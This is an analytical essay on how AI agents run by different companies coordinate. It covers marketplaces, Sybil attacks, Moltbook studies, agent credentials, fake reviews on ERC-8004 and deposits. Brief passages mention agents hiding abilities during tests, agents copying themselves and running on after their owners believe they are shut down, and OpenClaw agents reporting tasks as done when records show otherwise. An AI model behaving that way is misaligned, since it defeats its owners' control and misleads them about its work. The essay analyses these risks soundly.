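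The theorem does not apply when one owner has an interest in both sides. If one department of a firm values its spare laptop at $40 and another values it at $60, the firm can see both figures and move the laptop. Running both agents is not enough if they work for different people, because those people can misstate their figures to their own agents. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had given higher asking prices in the interview. Their belongings may have been worth more, but they clearly had an incentive to exaggerate.

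### How far this answers the strong claim

A marketplace operator can exercise central control across organisations, contrary to the strong claim that no such control is possible. The operator decides who may trade, what an offer must contain, when buyers see it and when money is transferred. It can also suspend a seller immediately, without the seller's consent and without owning any of the agents. This is more control than a contract gives, because the other party can break a contract.

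The operator controls how agents deal with each other, while an owner controls the agents themselves. For the laptop purchase, the operator's control probably covers most of what the firm's orchestrator needs, because the firm can count the laptops when they arrive. It would be a poorer substitute for ownership in a security review, where the customer can't easily tell a thorough inspection from a careless one and would want to read the agent's trace.

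A narrower version of the claim is still true. No marketplace or contract gives one company an owner's access to another's instructions and private figures, and the theorem shows that without this access companies can lose some of the possible gains even when everyone follows the rules. They can still work together, though, and two companies that capture 84% of the value of trading are far better off than two that don't trade.

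The practical evidence is weaker than the argument. Microsoft and Anthropic each ran all the agents in their own marketplace. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within preset limits, but Reid and colleagues report that people still represent the suppliers. None of these cases shows how well an operator can enforce its rules on separately run agents whose owners would profit from breaking them.

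## Networks with no common authority

The laptop firm's researcher can also find a seller through a web search or a public list of agents. In that case, no marketplace operator is involved, and the two companies have no contract until they agree on a sale. Each company still controls its own agent but has no one to appeal to about the other company's agent.

The seller's agent can claim to represent any company. Reid and colleagues point out that no one has the authority to issue identities to every agent on the open internet. Companies that host agents can identify those on their own platforms, but they have no incentive to identify anyone else's. An agent that cheats can therefore come back under a new name.

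The seller can also come back under fifty names at once, because copying an agent costs almost nothing. If the researcher asks ten other agents whether the seller is reliable, the seller may own all ten. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, and it defeats any check that counts agents, such as a vote or an average of reviews.

The firm also can't find out which model the seller's agent runs on, or whether it is the same one as yesterday. If two sellers' agents agree on a laptop's specifications, the agreement may come from two separate sources or from one model making the same mistake twice. One successful test proves that an agent can do something, but an agent with a reason to hide an ability may not use it during the test.

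The agents also have no shared rule for stopping. Suppose the researcher may pay only after the sales agent reserves the stock, and the sales agent may reserve it only after payment. Both instructions are sensible, but the two agents will wait for each other until one side's time limit expires. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that such deadlocks, and endless loops, can arise even when each agent is safe by itself. Inside one firm, a developer would notice the problem and change one of the instructions.

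Larger failures are even harder to stop. If many companies' agents rely on a public price service that starts returning false prices, each company can disconnect its own agents, but nobody can pause them all. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply, but according to Reid and colleagues, a similar halt for agents would have to work across platforms and registries with different operators, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering one. They also discuss an agent that copies itself, obtains computing power and keeps running after its owner believes it has shut down. The owner can limit copies and spending beforehand, but afterwards nobody has the authority to shut down every copy.

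### Two ways to deploy an agent among strangers

Reid and colleagues describe two opposite designs for a company that deploys an agent in these conditions anyway. The first limits the agent so tightly that a hostile stranger gains little from misleading it. A laptop seller could give its public agent access to the catalogue and a quote form, but no tool for issuing refunds or changing accounts. The agent follows a fixed procedure and treats outside text as data, never as instructions. Before launch, testers act as attackers.

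These are mostly the same mechanisms that a framework provides. They work with any outside agent because the owner applies them to its own agent, but they limit that agent to narrow jobs.

The other design is a general-purpose agent that follows voluntary standards. It has to connect to services that support those standards, find other agents that follow them, and verify their compliance. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance because several independent authorities operate side by side. One might issue identities, for example, while another keeps reviews. Reid and colleagues consider most of this infrastructure immature, and advise companies to assume that any stranger may be hostile and to limit what they risk on any one deal.

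For now, the narrow agent is the better choice for most companies because it doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. The laptop firm could let its research agent collect quotes from unfamiliar sellers but require a person to approve any new seller.

### Evidence from Moltbook

Most experiments on agents that can't trust each other are simulations. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the hidden deceivers won 70% of games. The game is roughly balanced for competent human players, so tests like this show how easily models fall for deceit. But a single research team ran all the agents, as in Contract Net and AgentNet, so no separate owners had anything at stake.

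Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026 and provides field data on networks with no common authority. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, and their owners set them up independently. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, stresses that its researchers neither created nor controlled the agents they studied.

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) found very little collaboration among 90,704 agents over three weeks. Only 164 of 60,045 technical threads qualified as collaborative, meaning that at least three agents exchanged at least five comments over at least half an hour. Of those 164, about 11 (6.7%) counted as successful. On average, the collaborative threads scored 0.88 standard deviations below comparable threads with a single agent.

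That comparison has two weaknesses. Yee and Koh warn that the collaborative threads may have involved harder problems. Their score also measures whether a thread contains code, tests and valid syntax, not whether the code solved the problem, so a group that reached a good answer in plain English would probably have failed. The finding that collaboration was rare is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the score.

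Ordinary conversation was scarce too. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days for *Form Without Function*. Only 3.3% of interactions between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) is more positive. It found that Moltbook shares many statistical regularities with human communities, though a crowd can show such regularities without its members working together.

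The longest record is in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents up to mid-June. The paper measures how much an agent's posts differed from one another within a week, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79, and the agents' posts became less varied over the weeks. The agents clearly offer less variety than their number suggests, though similar posts don't prove that they make similar mistakes.

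### How far people steered the agents

Owners decide much of what their agents do on Moltbook. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), they write files, much like role prompts, that set what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. Of 53 owners Lai and colleagues surveyed, 94% had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds did so at least weekly. The survey covered only owners of unusually distinctive agents, and fewer than a fifth of those invited gave valid answers, so typical owners may intervene less.

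Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect direct human prompting from the timing of posts. An agent left to itself wakes on a schedule, so its posts should be evenly spaced. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0 for the gaps between its posts. Gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours also average four hours, but their CoV is about 1.06. Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (CoV below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (CoV above 1), with the rest unclear.

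The second figure is probably too high. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, but about a quarter of these agents' actions came less than a second after the previous one. No person types that fast, so scripts can also produce irregular timing. The 15.3% can include agents under human influence, since an agent can post on schedule and still follow its owner's files closely.

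Moltbook had far fewer separate parties than agents. Li reports that an exposed database linked the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents to roughly 17,000 human accounts, an average of about 88 agents each. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data until the platform intervened.

Moltbook does have an operator, and its standard setup instructs each agent to fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied six changes to the site's instructions. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed behaviour at once, while advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step on the checklist. The operator therefore had some of a framework developer's power to instruct agents, though any owner could remove the checklist from their own agent.

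The lack of collaboration on Moltbook may reflect the agents' checklist as much as the lack of a common owner. The agents had instructions to read, post and comment, not to finish a job together. Moltbook shows that a shared space and a common format don't produce teamwork by themselves, but it is weak evidence about agents from different companies that meet to complete a purchase. Outside Moltbook, *Governance by Design* (2026) finds that coordination among OpenClaw agents stays mostly within individual projects.

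### Verifiable identity

Inside a framework, the developer's program has a list of its agents and knows which one it is calling. Between strangers, a digital credential could take the place of that list:

1. An issuer checks who owns an agent and signs a credential that links the owner to the agent's secret key.
2. The agent shows the credential and signs a new message to prove that it holds the key.
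3. The other agent checks both signatures and the expiry date.
4. It decides whether it trusts the issuer.

Technical standards exist for the first three steps. The last step is the obstacle because no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists yet. Reid and colleagues compare the role of such an issuer with that of Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. They see no single party with the standing or funding to do the same for agents.

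Cancelling a stolen credential is also difficult because the issuer doesn't know everyone who might rely on it. Short expiry dates help, but they work poorly for long-running agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, model or software version, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour, as well as its name. Even this identity would not show whether the seller will deliver, just as the signature on an agent card does not.

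### Reputation

A developer can test an agent before relying on it. A buyer who can't test a stranger's agent can check how earlier customers fared. After each job, the customer posts a score to a public register. The next buyer averages these scores and deals only with agents whose average is above some threshold.

One such register is already in use. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined it on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, when it held about 173,000 agents and 155,000 reviews. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one declared service. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

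Fake reviews are also very cheap. If an agent has n reviews averaging m out of 100, the number of perfect scores needed to raise its average to a threshold t is:

k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten perfect scores to raise its average to 90, though the median agent needed only one. Posting ten would cost less than three cents in total on the cheapest of the three blockchains.

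Many people appear to have taken advantage of this. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on each blockchain as coordinated fakes because their accounts had received their first money from a common source. Honest strangers can also have a common source, so the true percentage may be lower. But the largest groups also reused scores and labels across many agents, as an automated campaign would.

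The register's designers expected other services to filter the reviews and never meant a raw average to serve as a trust score. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, capping each owner's influence and requiring proof of payment. A seller could get around the payment requirement by buying from itself, since the money returns to its own account.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a limit that is harder to evade. Agents extend limited trust to one another, and influence passes only through these trust links. A seller can create a thousand fake agents that all trust each other, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest agents extend to the group. The limit doesn't help against a seller that earns trust honestly and then abuses it.

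### A seller that cheats once

Suppose a seller buys laptops for $900 each and sells 50 a month, one per customer, at $940. It makes a profit of $2,000 a month, and its first 50 customers each rate it 100 out of 100. The laptop firm then pays $188,000 in advance for 200 laptops, and the seller ships nothing. The firm rates the seller 0, which lowers its average to 98.

An honest sale would have earned the seller $8,000, so cheating gains it an extra $180,000. Against this, it may lose its future business. If it values each month's profit 2% less than the previous month's, that business is worth:

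2,000 × 0.98 / (1 − 0.98) = $98,000

Cheating therefore pays even if every future customer learns of it and stays away. At these prices, the risk of losing its reputation deters the seller from cheating on orders of up to 108 laptops. That risk deters almost no cheating if the seller can start again under a new name, because the 50 small sales that rebuild its reputation are themselves profitable.

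The firm could ask for a deposit that the seller forfeits if it doesn't deliver, or split the order into ten batches of 20 and pay for each only after the previous one has arrived:

| Arrangement | Extra gain from cheating | Loss if the seller can't change its name | Loss if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order paid in advance | $180,000 | $98,000 | Almost nothing |
| The same, with a $100,000 deposit | $180,000 | $198,000 | $100,000 |
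| Ten batches, each paid in advance | $18,000 | $98,000 | Almost nothing |

If the seller has a fixed identity, either remedy makes honesty the better choice. Without one, the deposit would have to be about as large as the order. The batches would no longer deter the seller, but they would limit the firm's loss to $18,800.

### Deposits and checks on receipt

Deposits and payments can replace some of a framework's power to start and stop agents, because they give the other side a reason to do the work and to stop when it should. Someone has to hold the money and decide who gets it. A program on a blockchain can hold $100,000, but it can't check how many laptops reached a warehouse. If the buying firm decides alone, it can deny that the delivery arrived and claim the deposit. An independent checker would solve this, but it needs a trustworthy identity and reputation of its own. ERC-8004 includes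 a register for independent checks, but Xiong and colleagues found that it was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. Large deposits also exclude honest sellers that can't afford to lock up the money.

In a network with no common authority, the buyer checks each result on receipt instead of relying on an evaluator to decide whether a team has finished. The buyer sets the test before ordering, applies it to what arrives and only then pays or continues. The buyer therefore does not have to trust the seller's report, which is often wrong even when the seller does not intend to cheat. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) cites a live study in which OpenClaw agents reported tasks as done when the system's records showed otherwise. In the paper's own tests, OpenClaw completed only 42% of a set of errands, partly because it lacked some of the required tools.

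This method is the most dependable of the four, but it works only when checking is much easier than doing the job. The firm can count laptops and switch them on, but it can't easily tell whether a battery will fail after a year. Checking also doesn't stop the other agent from keeping or passing on whatever the firm sent it.

### The comparison with email and the web

Email and the web are evidence that strangers can work together without central direction. Their users follow shared standards, and no orchestrator tells a mail server when to send or a website what to publish. Wooldridge and colleagues give the example of Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to label products, addresses and events so that other people's software can recognise them. A2A's agent cards apply the same idea to agents.

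These standards coordinate format and delivery. A message can reach any address, but the recipient doesn't have to answer it, and a page can carry the correct label for "in stock" when the warehouse is empty. Wooldridge and colleagues distinguish a shared language from coordination, which they define as managing the ways in which one agent's actions help or obstruct another's. Moltbook delivered millions of comments with little coordination of this kind.

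The web relies on authorities as well as open standards. Certificate issuers vouch for a website's address, card companies handle payments, and courts settle disputes. None of them directs the whole web, so it is a working example of polycentric governance. Agents may be able to use some of these institutions instead of needing new ones. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

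This is probably enough for buying laptops from a stranger, but not for a job whose parts depend on one another, because on the web the user has to coordinate those parts. If an airline cancels a flight, its website doesn't change the traveller's hotel booking on another company's site. The traveller, or their agent, has to notice the cancellation and ask the hotel to change the booking, and the hotel may refuse.
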